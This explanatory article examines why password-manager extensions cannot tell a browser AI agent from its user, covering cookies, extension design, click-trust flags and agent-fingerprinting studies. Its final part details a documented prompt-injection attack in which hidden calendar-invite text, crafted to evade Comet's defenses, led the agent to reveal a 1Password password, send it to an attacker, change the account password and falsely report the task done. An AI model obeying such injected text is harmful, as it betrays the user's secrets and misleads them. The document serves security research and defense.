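# AI agents in the browser and password managers: why an extension cannot tell an agent from its user

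## What a browser, an extension and a password manager know about who is acting

A browser agent is software in which an AI model reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a task for a user. Agentic browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet and Google's Chrome with Gemini, have an agent built in. Agentic extensions, such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, add one to an ordinary browser. An extension is an add-on program that runs inside the browser with permissions the user has granted it. The agent often works in the same browser where its user reads email and pays bills, alongside any other extensions the user has installed. For many people, these include a password manager, which keeps logins in an encrypted store, the vault, and enters them into sign-in forms.

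Before it fills in a password, a password manager's extension checks whether the vault is unlocked and whether the open page belongs to the site for which the user saved that password. An agent in the user's browser can meet both conditions as well as the user can. This follows from the design of the web, in which sites deal with software and only indirectly with people. The W3C's *User Agents* (2026), a note from the architecture group of the web's main standards body, defines a user agent as any software that interacts with websites on behalf of its user. The note includes both web browsers and generative AI systems that perform automated actions for someone. By that definition, an ordinary browser and a browser agent both act for the user, and a request from either is the user's request.

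### Sessions, cookies and origins

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, is stateless, so a server treats each request separately unless something in it, such as a cookie, links it to earlier ones. MDN's *Using HTTP cookies*, a reference page for web developers, describes the usual sign-in sequence. The user submits a username and password through a form. If they are correct, the server sends back a cookie, a small piece of data, containing a session ID. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to later requests to the same site. As long as the ID stays valid, the server uses it to look up the account and return its pages, without needing the password again. This signed-in state is called a session.

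A website generally gives the session to whatever presents the cookie. The IETF's *Cookies* (2025), the current specification, warns that encrypting and signing a cookie does not stop an attacker from moving it from one browser to another. Anthropic's desktop app lets users move their own cookies into a built-in browser operated by its AI model, Claude. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes a button that imports cookies from Chrome, Edge, Brave or Firefox, so that the user stays signed in to the chosen sites.

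A browser holds pages from many sites and has to keep them from reading each other. It separates them by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port in a page's address. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* gives the example of a page loaded over http that tries to read a page loaded over https from the same host. The browser refuses because the schemes and ports differ. The rule is meant to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with sessions at honest ones. Modern browsers reinforce it with site isolation, which runs each website in its own operating-system process, as *Site Isolation is Dead* by Lee, Keum and colleagues explains. Cookies are separated less strictly than origins, since every port on a host shares them.

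The same-origin policy constrains code that a website supplies, not a browser agent. Hossen (2026) points out in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that an agent reads a page on one origin and acts on another in its next step, which makes it a channel between sites that the browser otherwise separates. People also move information between sites, for instance when they copy a confirmation code from an email into a shop's checkout page, and the policy does not restrict that either.

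### The parts of an extension

Extensions have more power than web pages, and they distribute it unevenly among their parts. MDN's *Anatomy of an extension* describes the following:

- The manifest is a file with the extension's name, its version and the permissions it requires.
- A background script responds to events in the browser independently of any page or window. It can use every extension interface for which the extension has permission.
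- Content scripts are the extension's own JavaScript, loaded into web pages, where they can read and change what is on the page.
- A pop-up is the small window that opens when the user clicks the extension's toolbar button. Its code has the same privileges as the background script.

A content script runs in the same process as code from a possibly hostile website, so browsers restrict it. Lee and colleagues note that it can typically send messages and use storage, but must send other requests to the background script.

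According to 1Password, for example, its password manager extension runs in a background page that scripts on websites cannot reach. The inline menu, a list of matching logins that appears below a sign-in field, sits in an iframe (a page embedded in another page) whose content comes from the extension. The same-origin policy therefore stops the surrounding page from reading the menu or interacting with it. Messages between the extension's parts travel over the browser's extension channel, where a page cannot intercept or forge them. Bitwarden, a rival product, has a similar arrangement. Its *Inline Autofill Menu* describes menu frames so restricted that they cannot call the extension's interfaces directly.

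All of these barriers guard against the web page, but not against the browser or its other extensions. 1Password acknowledges that its extension "assumes that you trust your web browser and your other browser extensions." The company advises anyone who needs untrusted extensions to consider a separate browser profile just for 1Password. Each profile in a browser has its own cookies, settings and extensions.

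Agentic extensions belong to the group that 1Password assumes the user trusts. The seven that Lee and colleagues examined generally had content scripts, a background script that connects to the AI model, and a task panel where the user types instructions. Their permissions can be very broad. According to OpenAI, the permissions in Chrome's prompt when a user installs the extension for its Codex agent include access to the page debugger, an interface that developer tools use to inspect and control pages, and permission to read and change all data on all websites.

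### An ordinary password fill

Suppose someone has saved a bank login in 1Password and opens the bank's sign-in page. The sequence below follows 1Password's descriptions of autofill and browser security.

1. The user unlocks the extension by typing the account password into the pop-up, or by unlocking the desktop app, which can share its locked or unlocked state with the extension. Before the app accepts the connection it verifies the extension's ID and, on macOS and Windows, the code signature of the browser. The extension can now decrypt saved items until it locks again, after an interval that the user can adjust.
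2. The extension compares the page's address with the address in the saved item. If the sign-in form sits in an iframe, the item has to match the origin of the iframe, or no fill takes place.
3. The user selects the login. 1Password never fills without some input, even when only one item matches. Some other password managers offer a setting that fills a matching login as soon as the page loads.
4. The extension enters the username and password and, by default, submits the form.
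5. The bank's server checks the password and returns a session cookie. The password manager's work is over, and the session lasts as long as the bank allows.

The code signature identifies the browser program. The unlocked vault identifies a 1Password account on a particular device, because the extension keeps a second secret, the Secret Key, in that browser's local storage. The address match identifies the site, and the bank's own check identifies the bank account. Only the unlocking comes close to testing for a person, and it shows only that somebody who could unlock the vault did so earlier, perhaps hours ago. Anything that operates the browser afterwards can use the unlocked vault.

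The remaining evidence of who is acting is the click, which the extension treats as the user's decision. 1Password describes user input as an anti-phishing mechanism, which makes sense because a malicious page cannot collect a password simply by loading a form. The browser also flags clicks fabricated by a page's own script, though that flag was designed with pages in mind. 1Password's position is that users become responsible for an item's security once they choose to fill it, but in practice "the user" is whoever or whatever made the selection.

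1Password already acknowledges that human users can click on something without meaning to. In clickjacking, a hostile page disguises or covers parts of the screen to trick a person into clicking on an autofill prompt. For risky sites, 1Password advises keeping the extension locked, so that a fill requires explicit intent. It also always asks for confirmation before filling a credit card, and its *Manage autofill confirmation prompts* explains how to turn on similar prompts for other items. A malicious page cannot hide these prompts. They are useful because they add a step at which a fill can be stopped, but a confirmation does not include a record of who gave it.

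### Three ways to run a browser agent

How much of this an agent can use depends on where it runs. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that run as extensions in the user's active browser, agents that launch a clean browser on the user's computer, and agents that work in a remote, sandboxed browser. An agentic browser used for everyday browsing belongs in the first group, since its agent also works with the user's cookies and logins.

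| Where the agent runs | Cookies and sessions | Extensions | Saved logins | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own browser | Everything in the profile | Everything the user has installed there | Available through the browser's or the extension's autofill | Claude in Chrome, Codex Chrome extension, Comet |
| A fresh browser on the user's computer | None at first; the user can sign in and sometimes import cookies | None from the user's profile | None at first | The browsers built into the ChatGPT and Claude desktop apps |
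| A remote browser | None at first; the user can sign in | None from the user's profile | None at first | ChatGPT's cloud browser |

OpenAI offers a Chrome extension, a built-in browser and a cloud browser. *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* directs users to the extension when a task needs their "existing Chrome profile, cookies, signed-in session, open tabs, or Chrome extensions." The built-in browser has its own state, and the cloud browser runs on remote machines. Anthropic offers an extension and a built-in browser. According to its *Claude in Chrome*, people new to browser use get the built-in browser by default, while existing users of the extension stay with it. Shapira and colleagues observe that an agent in a clean local browser still has access to the user's files, while an agent in a remote browser does not.

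Claude's built-in browser starts without the user's logins, but Anthropic warns that whatever a user signs in to there remains available to Claude in later sessions on that computer. Importing cookies can add existing logins immediately. Anthropic's two descriptions of the import disagree on whether sensitive sites are included by default. The help page says that every site in the list starts selected, with banking, email and sign-in providers labeled and placed at the top. *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* says that such sites are left out unless the user includes them.

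The remote browser also accumulates logged-in sessions, though it handles passwords somewhat more tightly. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a sign-in form that sends the username and password directly to the remote browser, where the model cannot see them. The session then persists for future tasks until it expires, so the model can use the account without ever seeing the password. The cloud browser also signs its requests cryptographically, which an agent in the user's own browser ordinarily does not do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how site operators can verify that a request came from ChatGPT.

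#### Why an agent in the user's browser inherits everything

Browsers attach permissions to profiles and programs. The session cookie belongs to the profile, permission to use the camera belongs to a website within that profile, and permission to read every page belongs to an extension. The password manager's unlocked state belongs to the running copy of its extension. None of these identifies who is operating the browser. A second person on a shared computer can have a separate account with its own files and rights, but an agent working in someone's everyday profile has no account of its own, so the browser cannot give it fewer permissions than the user has.

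Once a user has allowed a video-meeting site such as Google Meet to use the camera and microphone, the site keeps that permission. Shapira and colleagues describe an attack in which instructions planted on a web page lead an extension-based agent to start or join a meeting on such a site with video and sound on. Chrome does not ask the user again, because the site already has permission and the agent is acting in the same browser.

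Vendors offer these products because the agent inherits the user's signed-in sessions. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the extension for tasks that need signed-in browser state, such as work in Gmail or Salesforce. A vendor can change this default, though. OpenAI's agentic browser Atlas, which *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* lists as discontinued, had an optional logged-out mode. According to OpenAI, the agent in that mode used no existing cookies and did not log in to any account without specific approval.

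Vendors also build limits into the agent. Claude prompts the user before it acts on a site for the first time, and ChatGPT does so before it uses a new website unless the user has chosen a more permissive setting. These limits are useful, but they operate inside the agent's own software. The website still receives a request that, as Hossen puts it, is authenticated as the user, with a valid session attached.

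### Prompt injection

An agent with its user's access is a greater worry because other people can direct it too. They can do so through prompt injection, which is text in a page, email or file that an AI model takes as an instruction although its user did not give it. At each step, a browser agent sends the model the content of the current page along with the user's task, and the model answers with the next action, such as clicking a button. The model therefore receives the user's instructions together with any text a stranger has put on the page, and has to work out which to obey.

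Shapira and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot touch the agent's code, the user's task or the session, and can only place content where the agent will read it, such as in a product review, a forum post or an advertisement. They wrote what they call task-aligned injections, which look like help with the task, instead of crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. One example is a fake system note recommending that the reader also visit a certain website for a more complete analysis. They tested these injections on four agents, including OpenAI's Operator and the open-source Browser Use, in nine kinds of attack, and report success rates of 80 to 100 percent.

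Those figures describe the agents of 2025. Vendors have since added checks that compare an agent's actions with what the user asked for. Anthropic says its own safeguards reduce the risk but cannot remove it.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers called the underlying problem the "confused deputy" long before browser agents existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in SYSX, so the engineers gave it a "home files license" to write to any file in its home directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to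 the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the billing information was lost.

The user had no permission to write to that file and did not need it, because the compiler had permission. A confused deputy is a program, like this compiler, that uses authority from one party on a target chosen by another without checking that the authority was meant for that target.

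Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. If the compiler refused to write to other people's directories, it would block users who had good reasons to send output there. If it refused to write to any file in SYSX, it would block people with legitimate access who might want output there. If it refused only the name BILL, somebody would have to revise it whenever another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare tried a system call that let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two.

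Hardy's answer was the capability, a single item that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the compiler could not overwrite that file by mistake.

The IETF specification calls cookies a form of ambient authority, meaning authority that accompanies a request regardless of who composed it. One party can therefore choose the URL while another party's cookie authorizes the request. The best-known result is cross-site request forgery, in which one website causes the browser to send a request to another, and the browser adds the user's cookies. Websites defend against this by checking that a request came from their own form. Hossen notes that this check does not help against a misled browser agent, because the agent opens the genuine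 form and submits it just as the user would.

In a browser agent, the session corresponds to the home files license and the injected text to the file name. A password manager's address match is a partial remedy of the kind Hardy wanted, since it ties each password to the site that may receive it. Injected text cannot make autofill enter a bank password on the attacker's page, but it can still send the agent to the bank's site. There the address matches and the vault is unlocked, so clicking the saved login opens a session, whether the instruction came from the user or from a comment under a news article.

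## Whether a click can show that an agent made it: event flags and fingerprinting studies

When someone clicks on a web page, the browser creates an event, a small record that it passes to any script listening for clicks. The record includes the pointer's position, the time and a property called `isTrusted`, which is true for trusted events and false for all others. Extensions can read this property, so a password manager can ignore untrusted clicks. That protects the user from a page that fabricates a click on the password manager's menu. It does not reliably stop browser agents, because many of their clicks are trusted events too.

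WHATWG's DOM Standard makes `isTrusted` true if the "user agent", meaning the browser, dispatched the event. Events that a script creates and sends with `dispatchEvent()` are untrusted.

### Three clicks on one button

Suppose a page has a button, and an extension listens for clicks on it.

1. A person presses the mouse button. The operating system reports the press to the browser, which works out what lies under the pointer and dispatches a click event to the button. `isTrusted` is true.
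2. A script on the page creates a click event and sends it to the button with `dispatchEvent()`. `isTrusted` is false. It is also false if the script calls the button's `click()` method, although the browser dispatches the event in that case. The standard describes this as the "sole legacy exception" to its rule.
3. An agent sends the browser a command through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface that debugging tools use. The command gives a position and a mouse button. The browser handles it as mouse input and dispatches a click event. `isTrusted` is true.

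The agent's click is trusted because of how the debugging command works. Kania (2012), in *Web Inspector*, proposed the command for WebKit, the engine Chrome used at the time, and explained that it would call the engine's own methods for handling mouse events. A copy of the protocol's documentation from React Native lists fields for the type of event, the coordinates, any modifier keys, the time, the button and the number of clicks, but none for who or what requested the click. The protocol can also simulate touch, and the definition file from Chromium (2017) includes a field for the radius of the area touched.

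Extensions can use the same debugging interface if they have permission to debug pages, a permission that OpenAI's Codex extension requests. Daniel (2023), in *Add support for emitting isTrusted=true events from the chrome extension content script*, compared the available methods and found that only the debugging interface produced trusted events. Mouse and keyboard events from the extension's ordinary scripts were untrusted. An agentic extension can therefore produce trusted or untrusted clicks, depending on how its developers built it.

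### What the flag was for

The name `isTrusted` implies a broader test than the browser performs. *Intent to Implement and Ship* (Buchanan, 2015) announced the property for Chrome and described it as true when a user action generated the event. In the discussion that followed, Rick Byers, another Chromium developer, called the name confusing and suggested that "isNotDispatchedByScript" would fit better. Another participant reported that Android could not really distinguish a program's input from a user's. Byers would not have wanted the flag to reflect that distinction even if it were available.

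Buchanan added the flag mainly for an extension called Password Alert, which had to distinguish the user's events from those created by the page's own script. Extensions can rely on the flag for this because their content scripts run in an "isolated world", a JavaScript environment separate from the page's. On an ordinary page, a hostile script can tamper with the environment in which other scripts read the flag, and Buchanan wrote that for regular web pages the flag "does not really convey any kind of security guarantee."

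Some trusted events do not come from an input device. For example, a script can cause one by calling `focus()`, which moves the keyboard focus to a field (JetBrains' *isTrusted*, a reprint of MDN's description). In a discussion of the DOM Standard, van Kesteren (2016) concluded that almost any event the browser dispatches is trusted, except those made with `click()`, and that no simple rule explains this.

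The flag can also exclude people. Daniel was building an extension for people who control the browser without a mouse and keyboard. The extension converted their input into mouse and keyboard events, but pages usually ignored these events because they were untrusted. Dave Tapuska, a Chromium developer, recommended the debugging interface. Daniel objected that it starts a debugging session, which has nothing to do with offering another way to control a browser. Someone else proposed treating all events from extensions as trusted, since extensions can already do much more intrusive things to a page. Tapuska replied that this would change the definition of a trusted event, which depends only on whether the browser or a script dispatched it.

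A password manager that required trusted events could therefore refuse a person using an extension like Daniel's and accept an AI agent with debugging permission.

### Automation flags, user activation and input from the operating system

Another browser property, `navigator.webdriver`, is meant to reveal automation, but it describes the whole browser rather than individual clicks. According to MDN's *Navigator*, it is true in Chrome when the browser starts with certain command-line switches, such as those for automation or for headless mode, which shows no window. Firefox has similar settings. None of those conditions applies when a user opens Chrome normally and later asks an agentic extension to act.

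In *Intent to Implement & Ship*, Shekyan (2017) proposed adding the property to Chrome so that "co-operating" browsers could signal automation to websites. Sites were already looking for signs of automation to prevent abuses such as mass account creation, and a voluntary signal could save them some of that work. A Google engineer compared the property to the "evil bit", a joke proposal for malicious internet traffic to be labeled as such by its senders, and Shekyan agreed that the property was "not a protection from anything."

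User activation is closer to what a password manager needs. Browsers let pages do some things, such as open a new window, only if the user has recently interacted with the page. The HTML Standard's rule, which Nguyen (2023) quotes in *[user-activation] Fix html/user-activation/activation-trigger-pointerevent.html WPT*, requires a trusted event of a suitable type, such as a mouse press or most key presses. A mouse press sent through the debugging protocol qualifies because the rule relies on `isTrusted`. Browser developers use automated input themselves in Searchfox's *Test for keyboard activation trigger for ENTER key*, which checks activation by sending the Enter key from a program.

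Activation is an approximate test even with ordinary users. Eric (2020), in *browser basics user gestures*, calls it a "weak protection" that sometimes grants unwanted privileges and sometimes blocks actions unexpectedly.

Programs can also send mouse and keyboard input through the operating system. Some accessibility tools and some agents that control a whole desktop work this way. The browser receives the input much as it would from a physical device and dispatches the event itself, so the event is trusted under the DOM Standard.

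The table applies these rules to a browser that the user has started normally.

| Source of the click | `isTrusted` | Counts toward user activation | `navigator.webdriver` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person using a mouse | True | Yes | False |
| Script on the page | False | No | False |
| Agent using an extension's content script | False | No | False |
| Agent using the debugging protocol | True | Yes | False |
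| Program sending input through the operating system | True | Yes | False |

### A proposal to flag input from extensions

In February 2019, shekyan, in *[Proposal] Synthetic user events dispatched from isolated worlds*, proposed that the browser set `navigator.webdriver` to true when an extension dispatched a mouse or keyboard event, which would close part of this gap. A trial patch for Chrome checked whether the script constructing an event was in an extension's isolated world. If it was, the patch turned on the automation flag for the whole rendering process, the part of the browser that runs the page.

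If an extension inserted a script into the page, events from that script would not set the patch's flag. The check would also miss input from the debugging protocol, because no script constructs those events. The flag covered a whole process, so a page could detect that an extension had generated some input but not which click came from it.

The first person to reply thought the idea was too specific to extensions for a general web standard and recommended taking it to Mozilla or Chrome. The proposer answered that it should ideally cover input from any source other than "human interface devices" such as mice and keyboards. The respondent then suggested raising it with the group responsible for the WebDriver specification, and the archived discussion ends there. The conditions that MDN now lists for Chrome are all startup switches, so Chrome does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

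A rule based on human interface devices would have marked much of what browser agents do, but also the actions of people who use speech recognition or software like Daniel's. More recent proposals would have browsers label an agent's actions explicitly.

### Fingerprinting agents by how they behave

If the browser does not label a click, a website can still look for patterns in the visitor's browser and behavior. A browser fingerprint combines details such as screen size, fonts and time zone. A behavioral fingerprint describes how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer. Three studies from 2026 used such patterns to identify agents.

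They mostly report an F1 score, which combines two kinds of error. For any one agent, precision is the share of the classifier's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of that agent's sessions that it finds. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and 1 is perfect. With several agents to identify, researchers usually average the scores.

| Study | Agents or models | People | Best result | Weaker result | Where the agents ran |
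|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FP-Agent* | 7 agents | 56 | F1 of 1.00 with browser and behavioral features | F1 of 0.63 to 0.80 with behavior alone on an unfamiliar task | Five on local computers, two in the cloud |
| *Whose Agent Are You?* | 6 agents | 30 | 100% accuracy with behavioral features | 85.7% accuracy with request timing alone | Four of the six mostly or always in headless browsers |
| *Known By Their Actions* | 14 AI models | None | F1 of up to 0.96 for a single model | Near chance when other software controlled the browser | A fresh browser for each session |

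#### FP-Agent

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded what its visitors did. They asked agents and people to book a flight, shop, and reply in a forum. Each agent completed 1,000 trials, and 56 undergraduates supplied 546 human recordings. Atlas, Comet, Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and Skyvern ran on the researchers' own computers, while ChatGPT Agent and Manus ran in the cloud. Atlas, Comet and Claude for Chrome are agentic browsers or extensions that someone might use for everyday browsing.

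The researchers trained a classifier on 80 percent of the recordings and tested it on the rest. Using browser fingerprints alone, it reached an F1 of 0.82 across the seven agents and the human group. It was less reliable at separating Atlas, Browser Use and Claude, which sometimes shared a fingerprint because they ran on the same computers. No agent shared a fingerprint with a student, but the students used their own machines, and Wang and colleagues caution against expecting the same separation outside the study.

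The classifier did much better with behavioral features, reaching an F1 of 0.9994. The students moved the pointer in continuous paths, while the agents generated a single movement event where they clicked. Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT Agent pasted text into fields, and Claude normally filled a field in one step. Other agents sent keystrokes, but the students typed more slowly and with much more variation, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. With browser and behavioral features together, the classifier made no mistakes on the test recordings.

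This test used the same three tasks as the training. Wang and colleagues also trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. With behavior alone, F1 fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flight booking. Adding browser fingerprints raised the scores to between 0.93 and 0.97. These scores are averages that include cases where the classifier confused one agent with another, so they do not show how often it mistook a person for an agent.

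For comparison, the researchers turned on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots. FP-Agent detected all seven agents, but Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which appears in its directory of verified bots and was probably identifying itself. Cloudflare also stopped some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but Claude and Comet were running locally and still completed their tasks. FP-Agent had an advantage because it had been trained on recordings of those seven agents.

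#### Whose Agent Are You?

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each ran 30 times through seven pages with small puzzles, such as a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. The researchers compared the agents with 30 people who visited the same pages and with three conventional web crawlers.

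The researchers examined the timing of requests, the details of encrypted connections, the headers browsers send with requests, and behavior on the page. Behavioral features separated the agents and the people with 100 percent accuracy. Request timing alone identified people poorly, with an F1 score of 0.54. Connection details and headers identified people much better, with F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.95, but could not reliably tell the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents apart.

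The high scores for people partly reflect the setup. To protect participants' privacy, Kang and colleagues had them use an author's laptop, so features of that laptop could help identify the whole human group. When the researchers repeated the test without features likely to reveal the source of the traffic, the human score fell from 0.97 to 0.84 for connection details and from 0.95 to 0.94 for headers, while the behavioral score stayed perfect.

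Four of the six agents sent a header containing "HeadlessChrome" in at least 93 percent of requests. That header helps identify separate automated browsers, but it would not help detect an agentic extension in a user's normal profile, because that browser has a window and sends the same headers whether the user or the extension clicks a link.

#### Known By Their Actions

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a website already knows its visitor is an agent, and examines how the site could identify the AI model controlling it. Fourteen models completed search and shopping tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, all using the same harness, the software that turns a model's decisions into browser actions.

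F1 scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.96, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The most useful clue was timing, such as how long a model paused between actions and how much those pauses varied. The classifier needed many events to measure this, so its average F1 rose from 0.27 after ten events to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

A classifier trained with one harness performed close to chance when tested with another. Training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Recognizing a model absent from the training data was also difficult, and the classifier did worse than chance in several tests.

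Lugoloobi and colleagues see this kind of identification as a risk for the agent's user. A hostile website that recognizes the model could choose a prompt injection known to work on it and show ordinary content to everyone else.

### Whether a password manager could rely on these patterns

The results are encouraging for websites that want to measure or limit agent traffic, but a password manager has a harder problem. Its extension shares a browser with the agent, and screen size, fonts, connection details and headers are largely the same whoever is using that browser. The extension would have to rely mostly on behavior, which takes time to collect. FP-Agent's combined classifier stopped improving after about a minute and the behavior-only version needed about three, while filling a saved login can take one click.

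Control may also pass back and forth between the user and the agent. Someone might ask an agent to find a bill, take over to check the amount, and then let the agent continue. Each recording in the studies came entirely from an agent or entirely from a person, so the studies did not test whether a classifier could detect when control changed.

#### False alarms

Even a detector with a low error rate could raise many false alarms. A detector might catch 99 percent of fills by agents and wrongly flag 1 percent of fills by people. If agents make one fill in a hundred, then 10,000 fills include 100 by agents and 9,900 by people. The detector would flag 99 from each group, so half of its alarms would be false.

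The studies are too small to establish that real detectors would do even this well. Kang and colleagues' behavioral detection misclassified none of the 30 people tested, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10 percent. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of 30 correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 0.095.

False alarms would probably affect some users more than others. In FP-Agent, the lack of continuous pointer movement was among the strongest signs of an agent, but people who navigate by keyboard may not move a pointer at all. Speech recognition can enter a whole phrase at once, and some assistive software moves the pointer directly to a target. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their undergraduate participants do not represent the full range of human behavior. A password manager that refused to fill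 whenever input looked mechanical could lock out users who depend on assistive tools.

#### Agents that change

Agents also change faster than people do. ChatGPT Agent produced several browser fingerprints during the FP-Agent experiment, probably because OpenAI updated it. Claude normally filled each field in one step, but it typed one key at a time when a task's instructions asked it to. Atlas, one of the study's three agents for everyday browsing, has since been discontinued. A password manager would need new recordings whenever an important agent appeared or changed, and until it had them, it would have to guess how to treat unfamiliar behavior.

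Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the same agents. They argue that imitating people would be hard because an agent would have to match human behavior and network traffic at the same time, but they left the experiment for future work. An agent running in the user's own browser already produces matching network traffic.

#### A guess and a boundary

The password manager's address check has the same result however convincing a fake page looks. A behavioral classifier instead estimates the probability that an agent is acting, and someone has to choose how high that probability must be before the extension refuses to fill. Lowering the threshold stops more agents but also interrupts more people.

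A classifier's probability could still be useful for deciding when to ask for more proof. If a fill looked automated, the extension could ask the user to unlock it again with a fingerprint or the account password. A false alarm would delay the user by a few seconds, and an agent could not continue without help from someone able to unlock the vault. This would work best alongside fixed rules, because an agent that the classifier missed would face no extra check. No classifier is needed to detect an agent that declares itself, as in 1Password's agentic autofill.

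Even perfect detection would not show whether an agent was following its user's request or a prompt injection, since it could click the same way in both cases.

### When a person makes the click

An attacker can also trick a person into making a click. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2025, the researcher Marek Tóth presented a form of clickjacking that targets the menus password managers display on web pages. Tóth tested the extensions of eleven password managers, including 1Password and Bitwarden, and found that each was vulnerable to at least one version of the attack.

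In a typical case, someone opens a malicious page and sees an ordinary cookie notice. The page has also opened the password manager's menu, made it transparent and lined it up with the notice's button. The person clicks to dismiss the notice, but the click lands on the invisible menu. The extension then fills the selected information into a form on the page, where the attacker's script can read it. Although the page cannot read a menu in the extension's own frame, it can change how that frame looks.

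Credit cards and personal details were the easiest targets because password managers do not tie them to a particular website. Stealing a login was harder because the address check still applied. The attacker first needed a way to run a script on the site where the login belonged or, with some password managers, on a related subdomain. The victim's click was a trusted event, and the victim had moved the pointer along an ordinary human path before clicking.

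## Comet and the 1Password vault: an attack that used only the user's permissions

The address check made logins hard to steal by clickjacking, but a browser agent can open the vault and read a password without using autofill. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, published on March 3, 2026, describes how a calendar invitation led Perplexity's Comet to read a password stored in 1Password and send it to an attacker. In a longer version of the attack, Comet also changed the 1Password account password and sent the attacker the details needed to take over the account.

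Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security products for AI agents, reported the attack to Perplexity and 1Password on November 3, 2025. The user could have done by hand everything Comet did in the vault, and the attack did not depend on a software bug in Comet or 1Password.

### An unlocked extension in an agentic browser

Perplexity and 1Password had promoted using their products together. On September 17, 2025, 1Password (2025) announced that it was Perplexity's first security launch partner and had released an extension compatible with Comet. The announcement promised that credentials would "stay private, even when engaging with AI features," and a Perplexity executive called the result "secure by default." When customers raised concerns on its forum, 1Password assured them that neither Perplexity nor Comet had access to their information. The partnership did not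 change the vault's encryption, but encryption does not hide a password from an agent once the user's own browser has decrypted it and put it on the screen.

To sign in to 1Password on a new device, a user needs both the account password (1Password's name for the master password) and the Secret Key, which the user's device generates and 1Password cannot recover. Someone who steals or guesses only the account password therefore cannot open the vault from another computer.

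On a computer where the user has already set up and unlocked the extension, neither secret is much of an obstacle. Zenity Labs found that the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and, by default, automatically signed the browser in to 1Password.com, where users can view their vaults and manage their accounts. According to a later 1Password advisory, the sign-in page requests authentication details from the extension, which supplies them if the page is on an approved 1Password domain. The website therefore relies on the unlocked extension as proof that the user is present. A customer reported in *Security issue or 'feature'* (dragon1, 2026) that the sign-in worked even after they had deleted all the browser's cookies.

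Zenity Labs describes the eight hours as a default, but not every user's vault would have stayed unlocked that long. 1Password offers a "Balanced" preset that keeps the app unlocked for up to eight hours on Mac and Windows, and a stricter one that locks it whenever it is not in use. When a customer asked in November 2025 which preset was the default, an employee replied only that the default was to unlock with the account password. RandyG, in an older forum post in *Permanently changing the "Lock after system is idle for" setting*, gives the extension's default as ten minutes of inactivity.

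A ten-minute limit might not have helped much, because 1Password's inactivity timer runs only while there is no keyboard, mouse or trackpad activity in any app on the computer. Sandhu (2025), in *A simpler, faster way to unlock 1Password*, presents this as a convenience, since the app stays unlocked while people work on a trusted device. But someone who hands a task to Comet and then writes a report in another window also keeps the vault unlocked for Comet.

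### From an invitation to a stolen password

The attacker begins by sending the user a calendar invitation. Its description starts with ordinary meeting details, and the attacker's instructions are much further down, where a person is unlikely to look. Comet reads the whole description when the user asks it to handle the meeting. Zenity Labs calls this a "zero-click" attack because the user does nothing more after making that request.

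Comet's defenses against prompt injection were the only control at this stage, and the researchers designed their text to get past them. They had extracted Comet's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives the AI model, and imitated the format of its internal reminders. They also copied the way Comet represents buttons on a page, so part of the invitation looked clickable. The text mixed Hebrew with English and told a story about an assistant helping someone with a task, which made it look less like an order to steal a password.

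Comet then followed a link out of the calendar and went to 1Password.com. The unlocked extension in the user's browser signed it in without the account password or the Secret Key, both of which it would have needed on a stranger's computer. This all happened in Comet's side panel while the user could still see the calendar in the main window.

In the vault, Comet searched for a saved login, opened it and revealed the password. 1Password masks passwords, but revealing one takes a normal click on the page. Domain matching, which checks a site's address before autofill, did not apply because Comet read the password on 1Password's own site, as the owner would. The same-origin policy did not help either, because it restricts a page's scripts, not the agent.

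Comet delivered the username and password by opening a web address on the attacker's server that contained them. A server can record every address requested from it, so the attacker only had to look at the log. To the browser this was an ordinary page load, which required no special permission and prompted no warning. The injected instructions had described this step as confirming the meeting. Comet then returned to the calendar and reported that it had completed the user's task.

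Zenity Labs demonstrated the attack on a login it had set up for the purpose. It did not report how often Comet followed the instructions, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was.

### Taking over the account

An attacker who steals one password at a time still depends on the agent. Zenity Labs therefore wrote a second set of instructions for Comet to open the account settings on 1Password.com and change the account password, and delivered them through the same kind of invitation.

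Websites commonly ask for the current password before they accept a new one. This protects someone who walks away from a signed-in computer, because a passerby probably does not know the password. In this case the extension filled it in, which was possible only because the demonstration assumed the user had saved the 1Password account password in the vault. Domain matching allowed the fill, as designed, because the password belonged to the site requesting it.

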